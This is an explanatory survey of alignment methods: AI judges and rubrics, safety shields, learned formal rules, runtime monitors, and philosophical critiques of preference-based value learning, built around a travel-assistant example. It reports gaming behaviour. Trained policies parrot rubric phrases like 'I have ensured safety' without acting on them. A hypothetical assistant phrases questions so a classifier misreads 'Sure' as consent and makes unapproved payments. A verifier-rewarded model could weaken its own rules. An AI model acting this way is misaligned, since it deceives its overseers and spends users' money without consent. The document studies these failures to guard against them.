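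In law, precedents and appeals limit how freely judges can interpret a rule. He et al. tried two similar constraints on AI judges, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules and told the judges which method of interpretation to follow. Both constraints made a panel of judge models agree more often. But the judges could all agree and still be wrong, for example if they all took "harm" to mean only physical injury.

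Training can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

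Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of cases the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as giving the fare when the criterion required the fare and the luggage fee. In 35% it credited the response with something it never stated, and in 29% it accepted a response on roughly the right topic.

Training with the stronger judge still led to overoptimisation, because the rubric didn't fully capture response quality. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without a rubric preferred the model before training. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The gains came mainly from criteria that reward a response for including something, so the model could easily raise its score by adding more claims.

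Shan and Shao describe a cruder trick, in which a policy repeats the rubric's words, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing what those words describe. They class overoptimisation and sensitivity to a rubric's wording as established findings. They also suspect that the effective meaning of a criterion drifts during training as the responses change. They propose measuring this drift by rescoring a fixed set of responses, but nobody has validated the measure yet.

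*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles alone are not a good way to predict what a model will do in a new situation, because their meaning depends on how the model generally understands the words. It recommends adding human decisions on particular cases, from varied settings and cultures. For the travel assistant, developers could have travellers settle a few hundred disputed itineraries, show the judge some of those decisions as precedents, and use the rest to test whether it applies the criteria as the travellers do.

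## Combining formal guarantees with learned preferences

In a weighted rubric or a learned reward function, a strength can offset a failure, so a fast flight can make up for an unconfirmed payment. Developers who want a limit to hold regardless of the score can combine a formal rule with learned preferences. They can enforce the rule on a trained policy's actions, learn the rule from people's answers, use rules to label the training data, or write a rule whose terms a neural network interprets. Each design comes with a proof of some property, but the proof depends on assumptions that only testing can check.

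### A shield around a learned policy

A shield checks each action the policy proposes before it takes effect, and replaces any action that the rule forbids with one it allows. The travel assistant that learned its spending limit as a penalty of 100 points bought a €300 flight while its user slept. A shield would have blocked the payment without requiring any change to the assistant's learned preferences or scores.

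*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical shields guarantee that a system starting in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and that the shield never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment described by states, actions and transition probabilities.) But a classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad state, even if the chance is tiny. If the rule is "never strand the traveller", the shield blocks almost every trip, because any train can break down.

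Some later shields tolerate small risks by blocking an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck and colleagues point out that these shields guarantee nothing about the whole run, because the risks add up. For example, if ten connections each have a 2% chance of failing, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails.

They also prove that once a rule allows some risk, no shield of the usual kind can keep both classical guarantees. Suppose the traveller accepts a 10% chance of being stranded. The weather will send them through Madrid or Paris with equal probability, and in either city the assistant can book a safe connection or a tight one that strands them 20% of the time. Booking the tight connection in only one of the cities strands them 10% of the time overall, which the rule allows, but booking it in both strands them 20% of the time. The shield has information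 only about the city they reach. If it allows the tight connection in both cities, the assistant can break the rule. If it blocks the tight connection in either city, it interferes with an assistant that would book it only there and so obey the rule.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Most shields also require the true transition probabilities, which developers rarely have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples. If 2 out of 100 sampled connections failed, the best single estimate of the failure probability is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With 20 failures in 1,000 samples, the interval narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%.

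Such an estimate is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" means that it gives a range instead of an exact value, and "probably" means that the range contains the true value with a stated confidence. When many probabilities are unknown, each range has to be wider so that all the ranges are likely to be right at once. For 95% confidence that 1,000 ranges are all right, the method needs 99.995% confidence in each.

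The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges and keeps a budget for the remaining risk. If the budget is 10% and a connection fails at most 7% of the time, the budget $b$ for the rest of the journey must satisfy

$$0.07 \times 1 + 0.93 \times b \leq 0.10,$$

so $b$ is about 3.2%. Along with each action, the policy has to divide the budget among the possible next states. This avoids the problem with Madrid and Paris. The assistant can assign a 20% risk to Madrid and none to Paris, or the reverse, but it can't assign 20% to both.

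The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the traveller gets stranded on at most 10% of trips. The 10% is the limit on the risk for each trip. The 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the samples were misleading, in which case the shield could be too lenient on every trip.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. In the standard Pacman game, the agent had to avoid the ghost with a probability of at least 95% and was rewarded for collecting coins. The shield left out the coins and tracked only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which took 4,624 states. Tracking the coins as well would have multiplied the number of states by up to 268 million. A shield for the travel assistant could similarly leave out what an hour is worth to the user.

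The robust shield met the required safety level in all six environments. A shield that treated the best single estimates as exact often earned high rewards but often fell short of that level at small and moderate sample sizes. With few samples, the robust shield was overcautious, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were too wide to build a shield. With up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the robust shield's rewards came close to those of a shield given the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, too few to tell a 95% success rate from 90%, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the runs.

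The proof assumes that the samples come from the environment where the system will work. It also requires a list of all possible outcomes, or a minimum probability for each possible outcome. If none of the sampled trains was cancelled, the sample alone can't show that cancellations are impossible. The researchers could sample a simulator as often as they liked. A travel company would have to compare its simulator with real journeys, and repeat the comparison when timetables change.

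In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) show how the guarantee weakens as developers know less. Their system trains a second policy only to avoid breaking the rule. This backup takes over whenever the main policy's next action would make the risk of breaking the rule too high, even if the backup took control afterwards. For the travel assistant, the backup might book refundable tickets on direct trains. If the developers know the transition probabilities, the required safety level holds from the start of training. If they estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. If they build no model and train the system to predict the risk directly, the guarantee is only that the predictions eventually converge.

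### Learning the rule from people's answers

A shield enforces whatever rule it is given, even if the rule limits single payments and the user cares about the cost of the whole trip. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns the rule by asking whether example runs are acceptable and which of them are better. An answer about acceptability carries more information, but the paper cites evidence that people answer comparisons more accurately.

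The algorithm assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. So if a person prefers run A to run B, any candidate rule that forbids A and allows B must be wrong. Suppose there are four candidates for the spending rule, because the €250 limit may apply to each payment or to each trip, and one confirmation may cover all later purchases or only one.

| Candidate rule | Two unconfirmed €200 payments for one trip | One unconfirmed €260 payment | One confirmation, then two separate €300 trips |
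|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment, one confirmation covers everything | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Per payment, confirm each purchase | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Per trip, one confirmation covers everything | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Per trip, confirm each purchase | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

The algorithm has the user compare the single €260 payment with the two €200 payments, and the user prefers the single payment because it costs less. This eliminates both per-payment rules, although the user hasn't called either run acceptable. The opposite preference would have eliminated no rules. The algorithm then has the user judge the two €300 trips after one confirmation. The user calls them unacceptable, which leaves only the last rule.

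At each step, the algorithm finds one question of each kind that would rule out many candidates even if it got the less helpful answer. It then chooses between them based on the penalty the developers assigned to each. If someone's answers contradict each other, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the algorithm can find and drop the conflicting answers.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on rules of the form "no more than $n$ zeros in a row". If zeros are payments and ones are confirmations, such a rule would limit how many payments the assistant can make without checking. The table shows the average number of questions for rules of different sizes, where a rule's size is the number of situations it distinguishes. The spending rule that requires a new confirmation before each large payment has size three (waiting for a confirmation, confirmed, and broken).

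| Size of rule | "Acceptable?" (equal costs) | "Which is better?" (equal costs) | "Acceptable?" (8 times the cost) | "Which is better?" (8 times the cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 147.2 |
| 6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 218.6 |

In the last two columns, each acceptability question counted as eight comparisons, so the algorithm asked fewer acceptability questions. But it often added too many comparisons to make up for this. For the largest rule, it avoided about 9 acceptability questions, equivalent to about 72 comparisons, by asking 184 more comparisons. It did better on a robot navigation task, where it asked about two extra comparisons for each acceptability question it avoided. On a standard set of seven test rules, with the same weighting, mixing the two kinds of question gave a lower weighted total than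 asking only about acceptability for five rules and a higher one for the two hardest.

These counts exclude the questions that ask someone to confirm that the algorithm's proposed rule is right or supply a run that it gets wrong. In the experiments, a program with access to the true rule answered every question. Real users don't know the rule in that form, so developers would have to test the proposed rule on many sampled runs instead.

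Shah and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds the true rule if that rule is among the candidates and the user's answers fit the assumption about preferences. Real answers may not fit it. For example, the user stranded at night with a dead phone would rather the assistant bought the last seat home for €260 than left them at the station. The algorithm would then discard every rule that allows the night at the station and forbids the purchase. Yet the user might still want such a rule, despite preferring the purchase in this case, because they don't trust the assistant to recognise a real emergency. The algorithm would detect this conflict only if it also asked whether each run was acceptable.

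### Checking the labels before training

Developers can also use logic to produce the data a policy learns from. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) describe a system that labels which of two chatbot responses to a request is better from a safety point of view. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, fills in ten facts, such as the topic, whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these facts into a verdict on each response. For example, refusing a request on a harmless topic is an "unjustified refusal", and giving real information in reply to a request for a method on a sensitive topic is "harmful compliance". A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determines the label.

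The ten facts can combine in 5,120 ways. A logic solver checked all 25 pairs of rules that lead to different verdicts and found that no combination triggers both rules in a pair, which proves that the rules never contradict each other. But 476 combinations trigger no rule at all. In one of these, a user asks a plain factual question about a dangerous chemical, without mentioning study or requesting a method, and gets an informative answer. The rules give no verdict on that answer or on an ordinary refusal.

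Anyone with the stored facts can also recompute a label without running the language model again, and can see which fact or rule to dispute. The system labelled 465 of 481 pairs of responses. Another 11 were ties, and in the remaining 5, at least one response had no applicable rule.

To check whether the facts themselves were right, Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's answers about 200 requests with the most common answer among six human raters. The model judged fictional framing perfectly, but it was right only 76% of the time about whether a request asked for step-by-step instructions, with 43 false positives and no false negatives. It was right 78% of the time about whether a request was framed as learning or research, and 36 of its 37 errors were false positives. For eight of the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, it didn't fill in the form, and instead declined to provide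 such content and encouraged the person to seek help.

These errors can reverse a label. If the model wrongly marks the plain chemistry question as research, the rules rank an answer above a refusal. If it wrongly marks the question as a request for instructions, the rules rank the refusal higher. The solver's proof is valid in both cases. When a second language model filled in the facts about the requests, 46 of the 465 labels flipped, and when a third did, 40 flipped.

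Lyu and Rahmani then trained the language model Gemma-4-12B on the labels with DPO. Training cut its refusals of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 45.2% to 40.8%. Its refusals of toxic requests also fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%. They also had Llama judge the responses directly, without filling in the facts. The two methods disagreed on 93 of the 443 pairs that both could label. The model trained on the direct judgements refused 45.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 40.5% for the one trained on the rule-based labels, with no detectable difference on toxic requests. The rule-based labels therefore had a real advantage, but only on one measure, for one model and one set of pairs. Lyu and Rahmani detected refusals by matching text patterns, which doesn't measure whether the answers were safe or useful.

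### Training on a model checker's verdicts

In the chatbot system, the solver checked only the rules. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used a model checker to examine the responses themselves. They asked the language model Llama2-7B for step-by-step driving plans and turned each plan into a small program. The checker then tested each program against 15 traffic rules in a hand-built model of traffic lights, cars and pedestrians. For each pair of plans, they marked the one that satisfied more rules as preferred.

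In one of the original plans for turning right, the vehicle looked for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned. The checker found that the light could turn red and a car could arrive while the vehicle was checking for pedestrians. The researchers think a person reading the plan would be unlikely to notice this. After training on about 3,000 pairs, the language model produced a plan that combines the two checks in one step and satisfies every rule. The share of rules that its plans satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%.

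The checker's verdict on each plan is a proof, but training on the verdicts only makes good plans more likely, so developers would still have to check every new plan before a car used it. Counting broken rules also treats all rules as equally important, so a plan that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. Developers would have to learn from people which violations matter more.

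### Proofs about learned concepts

A driving rule about pedestrians is useful only if the car can detect pedestrians. Yang and colleagues argued that their results would carry over to real roads if the car's vision model was as accurate on real images as on simulated ones, and they found that its accuracy was roughly the same on both. But a model that misses one pedestrian in fifty in both settings would also meet this condition, and a program proven to stop for every detected pedestrian would not stop for those the model missed.

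Rules for language models have the same weak point. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) call whatever decides which basic facts are true at each step of a conversation a "labelling function". It can be a classifier, a reward model, another language model or a person. A monitor then applies temporal logic to those facts and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. Lyu and Rahmani cite this work as showing that monitors that get their facts from small models detect violations at least as well as leading language models acting as judges.

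Suppose the travel assistant has been proved to follow its spending rule, and a neural network reads the user's messages to decide whether *confirmed* is true. The assistant offers a €300 flight, and the user replies, "Sounds good, let me check with my partner." The network classifies this as a confirmation, and the assistant pays. Every step satisfies the rule, because the rule refers to the network's output and not to what the user meant.

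If the network wrongly classifies 1% of non-confirming replies as confirmations, and the user sends 20 non-confirming replies in a year, the chance of at least one unwanted purchase is about 18%. Testing can limit this risk but can't remove it, because even if the network makes no mistakes on 300 test replies, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

Training the policy can raise the error rate. An assistant that is rewarded for completed bookings may learn to ask, "Shall I go ahead, or would you like to hear about the seats?", because users often answer "Sure", which the network accepts. The test replies came from conversations with an earlier assistant that didn't ask such questions.

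*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines a correct monitor as one whose verdict matches that of a monitor with the true facts, at every point of every possible run. Nobody can check this for a network that reads free text, so developers must estimate how often the two verdicts differ. *PrefixGuard* (2026) includes a related check for language-model agents. It uses a fitted model of the agent's behaviour to predict how often the agent will break each of six rules, and lists these predictions beside the rates in test runs.

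The developers can also make the concept easier to get right. They could treat any doubtful reply as a refusal, so that most errors lead to an unnecessary question instead of an unwanted payment. Or they could replace the network with a button that shows the booking and its price. The proof would then depend on whether the button works and whether users read what it shows, which is much easier to test than whether a network interprets "sounds good" correctly.

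### What to prove, what to test, and what to revise

Proof works best for claims about a program's behaviour, while claims about people, or about the world outside the program, need tests. For the travel assistant, the work might divide like this:

| Claim | How to check it | What to change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The program never makes a large payment unless *confirmed* is true | Proof | The program |
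| *Confirmed* is true only when the user agreed to this purchase at this price | Tests on real replies to the current assistant | The network, or the way users confirm |
| Connections fail about as often as the shield assumes | Comparison with later journeys | The estimates, and then the shield |
| The rule forbids what the user objects to and allows the rest | Example runs, interviews and complaints | The rule, and then the proof |
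| An hour is worth €20 to the user | Choices under changed conditions | The preference model |

When a test fails, the developers first have to find out which claim was wrong, and a record of the facts at each step helps them do this. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that reports the step responsible for each violation and the facts that held at that step. The travel assistant would need to keep such a record even when no rule is broken, because a user can object to a run that satisfied every rule.

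Suppose two users complain about unwanted spending. In the first record, the network set *confirmed* to true after the user said "let me check with my partner", so the network was wrong and the rule was fine. Changing the rule to require two confirmations would not reliably fix this, because the network could misread both. In the second record, all the recorded facts were correct, but the assistant made two payments of €200 for one trip. Here the rule was wrong, and the developers should change it to cover total spending on the trip.

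They can then keep the €400 run as a permanent test case that every future version of the rule must reject, and add runs that users have accepted as cases it must still allow. After each change they have to repeat both the proof and the tests, because a policy trained under the new rule may behave differently. For instance, once the limit applies to each trip, the assistant may start booking the hotel as a separate trip.

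*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) is a research agenda, without experiments, that proposes automating much of this cycle. A language model would write a specification and a world model, and a verifier would check them and return counterexamples. The language model would revise its work, and the agent would then act, collect new data and start again. One example is a delivery robot whose world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe. The robot has never encountered the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified until there is more data.

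Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model. That could work well for world models, which new data can contradict. It is riskier for specifications, because the easiest way to pass a check is to write a weaker rule. A robot can reasonably revise its route without asking anyone if a corridor is blocked, but the travel assistant shouldn't be able to raise its spending limit if it can't find a trip within it.

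## Whether human values fit in a fixed formal object

Every check on the travel assistant has assumed that its user has preferences that a model can get right or wrong. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. They think people's values don't have a form that a reward function, a logical formula or a written constitution could capture, even with better data and drafting.

### The case against preferences

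Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the usual approach "preferentism" and break it down into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should meet this standard.
3. Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible.
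4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences as far as possible.

Preferentism is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never define or describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample favours such papers, because the researchers built it from works that cite four well-known papers, most of them about learning from human feedback. The raters agreed much more often on whether a paper relies on preferences (86%) than on whether it treats values as fixed or changing (51%).

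The thesis about behaviour fails if people sometimes prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good. Suppose the traveller has one free week and could spend it with an ageing father in Lisbon or at an old friend's wedding in Kraków. They can't say which is better. If the trips were equally good, a €10 discount on the Lisbon fare would make them prefer Lisbon, but it doesn't. No utility function fits this pattern. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. A defender of utility functions can reply that the traveller has a ranking but can't tell what it is. Even so, the assistant couldn't learn that ranking just by asking before the tickets sell out.

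A preference also leaves out the reason behind it. One traveller avoids night coaches because they can't sleep sitting up, and another because they were once robbed on one. Their booking records look the same, but a coach with beds would suit only the first.

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that a trader could exploit anyone who doesn't. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Lisbon and swaps it for one to Kraków, since neither trip is better. The trader then offers the Lisbon ticket back for €10, and the traveller accepts because neither option is better, even with the fee. They now have the ticket they started with and €10 less. But the traveller can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent can have incomplete preferences. They add that utility theory doesn't address which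 preferences are acceptable.

They also see a safety problem in giving a general-purpose system one utility function for everything. An assistant that earns points across all of a user's requests has an incentive to steer the user towards easy requests, such as those for direct flights. They would prefer a system that ranks results within each task and has no preference between tasks, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

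Changing preferences are a problem for the thesis about aligning a system with one person. If an assistant keeps suggesting beach holidays until its user wants no other kind, it has satisfied the user's preferences at every step. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on expressed preferences can't be used to distinguish respecting what people want from shaping it.

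The best-known argument for combining preferences is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that the system and all the people maximise expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers an option whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's. The theorem doesn't apply to people with incomplete preferences, and it doesn't specify the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that annotators are often judging an answer against a standard, such as harmlessness, rather than reporting their own interests.

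### Norms for an assistant's role

Their alternative rests on this argument:

1. The target for a general-purpose assistant has to settle what it should do when a person's preferences are incomplete, change over time or would harm others.
2. Preferences alone don't settle this.
3. Norms for the assistant's role can settle it, if the people affected agree on them.

They conclude that alignment should target such norms and treat preferences as evidence of what people value. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and respects other people.

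This changes nothing for most bookings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning among the tasks for which a single score is reasonable, since people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. The choice between Lisbon and Kraków is different. An assistant that maximises estimated utility would book whichever trip scored slightly higher. A good assistant would explain what each trip involves and let the traveller decide.

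The answers also differ when other people bear the cost. Suppose a train is full except for its wheelchair spaces, and the assistant could get one by ticking a box. Over a year, doing this would save 1,000 users €10 each and leave five wheelchair users stranded, at a cost of €500 each. If we measure utility in euros, the total gain is €10,000 and the total loss is €2,500, so an assistant that maximises the sum ticks the box. The stricter version of the alternative requires norms that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and the wheelchair users could reasonably reject a norm that allows this.

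The weakest premise is that norms can settle such cases. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the people negotiating the norms hold them. It proposes minimum requirements that no agreement can override, but someone has to choose those requirements, and people will disagree about them too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for valuing everything. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest using the norms that people would agree to. But developers would need a preference model, in the broad sense, to predict those norms. They would have to validate it like any other, with norms as the options instead of trips.

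Smart and colleagues want developers to draw on anthropology as well. They call an account of values "thin" if it reduces them to scores or choices, and "thick" if it describes what people mean by a value in a particular setting. For example, arriving on time may mean reaching a meeting before it starts, or a grandmother's house before she serves dinner. They don't say how to train a system on such descriptions. Their practical proposal is that developers specify whose values they are modelling, which 91% of the papers in the review didn't do.

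### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, makes a more general argument, which applies to learned reward models and written constitutions alike:

1. Facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to do. (This is the gap between "is" and "ought" that the philosopher David Hume described.)
2. People have several values with no common measure, such as liberty and equality, so no consistent function can represent them all.
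3. Circumstances change, partly because of the AI system itself, so any fixed description of values eventually stops fitting.

The conclusion is that every attempt to specify human values completely will be incomplete, inconsistent or obsolete. Spizzirri calls this the specification trap.

The gap between "is" and "ought" concerns justification. A million bookings can't prove that an assistant ought to follow its user's wishes, but developers can adopt that principle and then use the bookings as evidence of what the user wishes. Hume's point doesn't show that the principle is wrong, though it may be, or that no correct specification exists. Hume's point applies equally to the open-ended approach Spizzirri prefers, and Spizzirri accepts that nothing can close the gap.

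Plural values can't be reduced to a single score for everything, but a fixed formal object can represent them. For example, a ranking with gaps can leave Lisbon and Kraków unranked against each other and still be consistent.

Only the point about changing circumstances is an objection to fixed descriptions as such. Suppose the developers wrote the spending rule when people still read what they were confirming. After 300 requests for confirmation from the assistant, the user taps "yes" without looking. The assistant has changed what a confirmation means, so the rule no longer protects the user, and the change isn't visible in the log of confirmations.

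Combining the premises doesn't make the argument much stronger, because each leads to a different problem. In a 2026 revision, Spizzirri challenges critics to escape all of the problems at once without trading one for another. An assistant could book a trip well without a complete description of human values, by using a ranking with gaps and asking its user about anything the ranking doesn't cover. Spizzirri also accepts that partial specifications can work in practice if people keep revising them.

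Developers do revise them, by retraining models and amending specifications, and Spizzirri treats this as the most important objection. Spizzirri replies that each update only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the system optimises until the next update. Even a model whose weights change continuously is closed, in Spizzirri's sense, if its objective and concepts stay the same. An open system would revise both as it worked, through continual contact with people.

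This may be right about the model, but it leaves out the developers. When they change the spending limit from each payment to each trip, they revise the concept of a purchase as well as the rule. The model and its developers can together make revisions that the model can't make alone. Success then depends on whether they correct problems before the system does too much harm. OpenAI, for instance, began to reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Spizzirri expects more capable systems to exploit the gaps faster than updates can close them. That may turn out to be true, but a prediction about speed doesn't prove that specification must fail.

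Open systems also have risks. For example, an assistant that could revise its own idea of a spending limit would be hard to trust with a bank card. Spizzirri acknowledges that such a system's values could drift away from people's, that someone could manipulate the process, and that checking the result would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. The 2025 paper proposes an experiment with learning agents in Minecraft but has no results.

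### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses information theory to argue that no specification can completely capture harm. Let $O$ be the true answer to whether a case is harmful, and let $I$ be the information in the specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures the uncertainty about the answer, in bits. The mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes:

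$$I(O; I) = H(O) - H(O \mid I).$$

The argument has two premises:

1. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. Capturing harm completely would require $I(O; I) = H(O)$, which means that the specification determines the right answer in every case.

Young concludes that $I(O; I) < H(O)$ for every specification.

The argument is weak because the word "external" is ambiguous. If it means only that harm exists outside the specification, the conclusion doesn't follow. A railway's timetable exists outside a traveller's phone, but the phone can hold a perfect copy. If "external" means that the specification lacks some information about harm, the conclusion follows only because the premise already assumes it.

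A later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), relies instead on harm being ambiguous, so that $H(O) > 0$, and on the data processing inequality. This theorem states that processing data can't add information about its source. It shows that $I(O; I)$ can't exceed $H(O)$, but the two can still be equal. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a written record of the result captures all of it.

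Young also proposes the ratio $I(O; I) / H(O)$ as a measure of how well aligned a system is. If a tenth of the assistant's proposed bookings are harmful, and the spending rule blocks half of those and nothing else, the ratio is 0.40. But the ratio measures only information, so a system can get a perfect score and still do the wrong thing. A specification that classed every harmful booking as safe and every safe one as harmful would score 1, because reversing its answers gives the right ones.

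The conclusion may be true even though the proof fails. Young's example is a medical system that has to choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. People can know all the medical facts and still disagree about which choice does less harm. Also, probably no one could list every way a trip could go wrong.

But a rule can be useful without being complete. In the example above, the spending rule prevents half of the harmful bookings. Young accepts that systems can operate safely with incomplete specifications, and suggests physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that would work like a circuit breaker. A prepaid card would limit the travel assistant in a similar way. With €250 on the card, the assistant can't spend €400, whether in one payment or two.

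*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions are a better basis for alignment than preferences. Which response is better depends on the context and on many qualities that affect one another, so no finite set of rules or examples can cover every case. Prohibitions are often easier to check, but some, such as "Never let the user down", are as vague as any preference. They also aren't enough by themselves, because an assistant asked to make a booking could obey a spending limit by booking nothing.

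Young also shows that even a simplified version of checking whether an AI has interpreted its instructions consistently is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Developers can still check many particular specifications, as the logic solver did with the rules for labelling chatbot responses.

### Preferences without a single scale

Defenders of preference models can accept much of this criticism, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences can serve as proxies for values. A model can also represent the gaps in someone's preferences, for example by using a set of utility functions and ranking A above B only if every function in the set does.

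Suppose our traveller thinks an hour is worth somewhere between €10 and €20. The original three tickets then have these scores:

| Ticket | Score at €10 an hour | Score at €20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Coach (€90, nine hours) | −180 | −270 |
| Train (€150, five hours) | −200 | −250 |
| Flight (€240, three hours) | −270 | −300 |

The coach and the train both beat the flight throughout the range, but which of them is better depends on the value of an hour. The assistant can therefore rule out the flight and let the traveller choose between the other two. It can narrow or move the range as it gets feedback on each trip.

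A few questions will help if the traveller has an exact value in mind and hasn't worked it out, but if they have no exact value, their answers will mean little. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently next time. Since a robot in the off-switch game has less reason to defer to such a person, requiring users to always choose one option could lead an assistant to defer to them less.

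Benavoli and colleagues also describe lexicographic utilities, which rank values without trading them off. Such a utility compares options by the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. If obeying a shutdown order comes first, no saving of time or money can outweigh it. A lexicographic utility is also a fixed formal object, though its values have no common scale.

Some dilemmas disappear when people examine their options more closely. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who fight over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They prove that, under broad conditions, a person can expect to gain by refining their options and values before choosing. Suppose a vague plan is worth 10 on average, and the person works out that one version is worth 8 and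 another 12. They can then choose the one worth 12. This calculation leaves out the time and effort spent thinking. Our traveller might discover that what matters to their father is having company in spring, when there is no wedding to miss. They could then make both trips without deciding which was worth more.

Researchers can also treat many apparent mistakes as the result of limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. This would make some explanations of the late bookings more plausible than others, but it wouldn't show with certainty what the late booker wants.

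### What to test a preference model against

If a person has no true reward function, an assistant's regret has no single figure, but developers can still calculate it for each value the traveller might place on an hour. If an hour is worth between €10 and €20, booking the coach or the train leaves the traveller at most €20 worse off than with the best ticket, while booking the flight leaves them between €50 and €90 worse off. The flight is therefore a mistake at every value the traveller might accept, even though neither the coach nor the train is the single right choice.

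Each view of values leads to a different test:

| View of values | What developers would test |
|---|---|
| People have a complete ranking but express it imperfectly | Whether the model predicts their considered choices, including under new conditions |
| People's rankings have gaps | Whether the model predicts when people will decline to choose, and whether a small discount changes that |
| Norms for a role are the target | Whether everyone affected, including people who don't use the assistant, thinks it kept to the agreed norms |
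| Values develop through an open process | Whether the system responds to good reasons and resists manipulation as circumstances change |
| Nobody can specify harm completely | Whether each rule prevents the harms it covers, and which harms it misses |
| Values get their meaning from a setting | Whether a particular group recognises the model's description of what it values |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes using human feedback to train an ethical decision system for self-driving cars. One of the system's targets was utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes. The raters instead rewarded choices that looked heroic, and the system learned to make them. When the researchers removed the human feedback, its accuracy by the utilitarian standard recovered. The feedback had made the system worse at following utilitarianism,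 but it may have succeeded in teaching the system what the raters approved of. Developers have to decide which of these goals a preference model should meet before they can say whether it passed.
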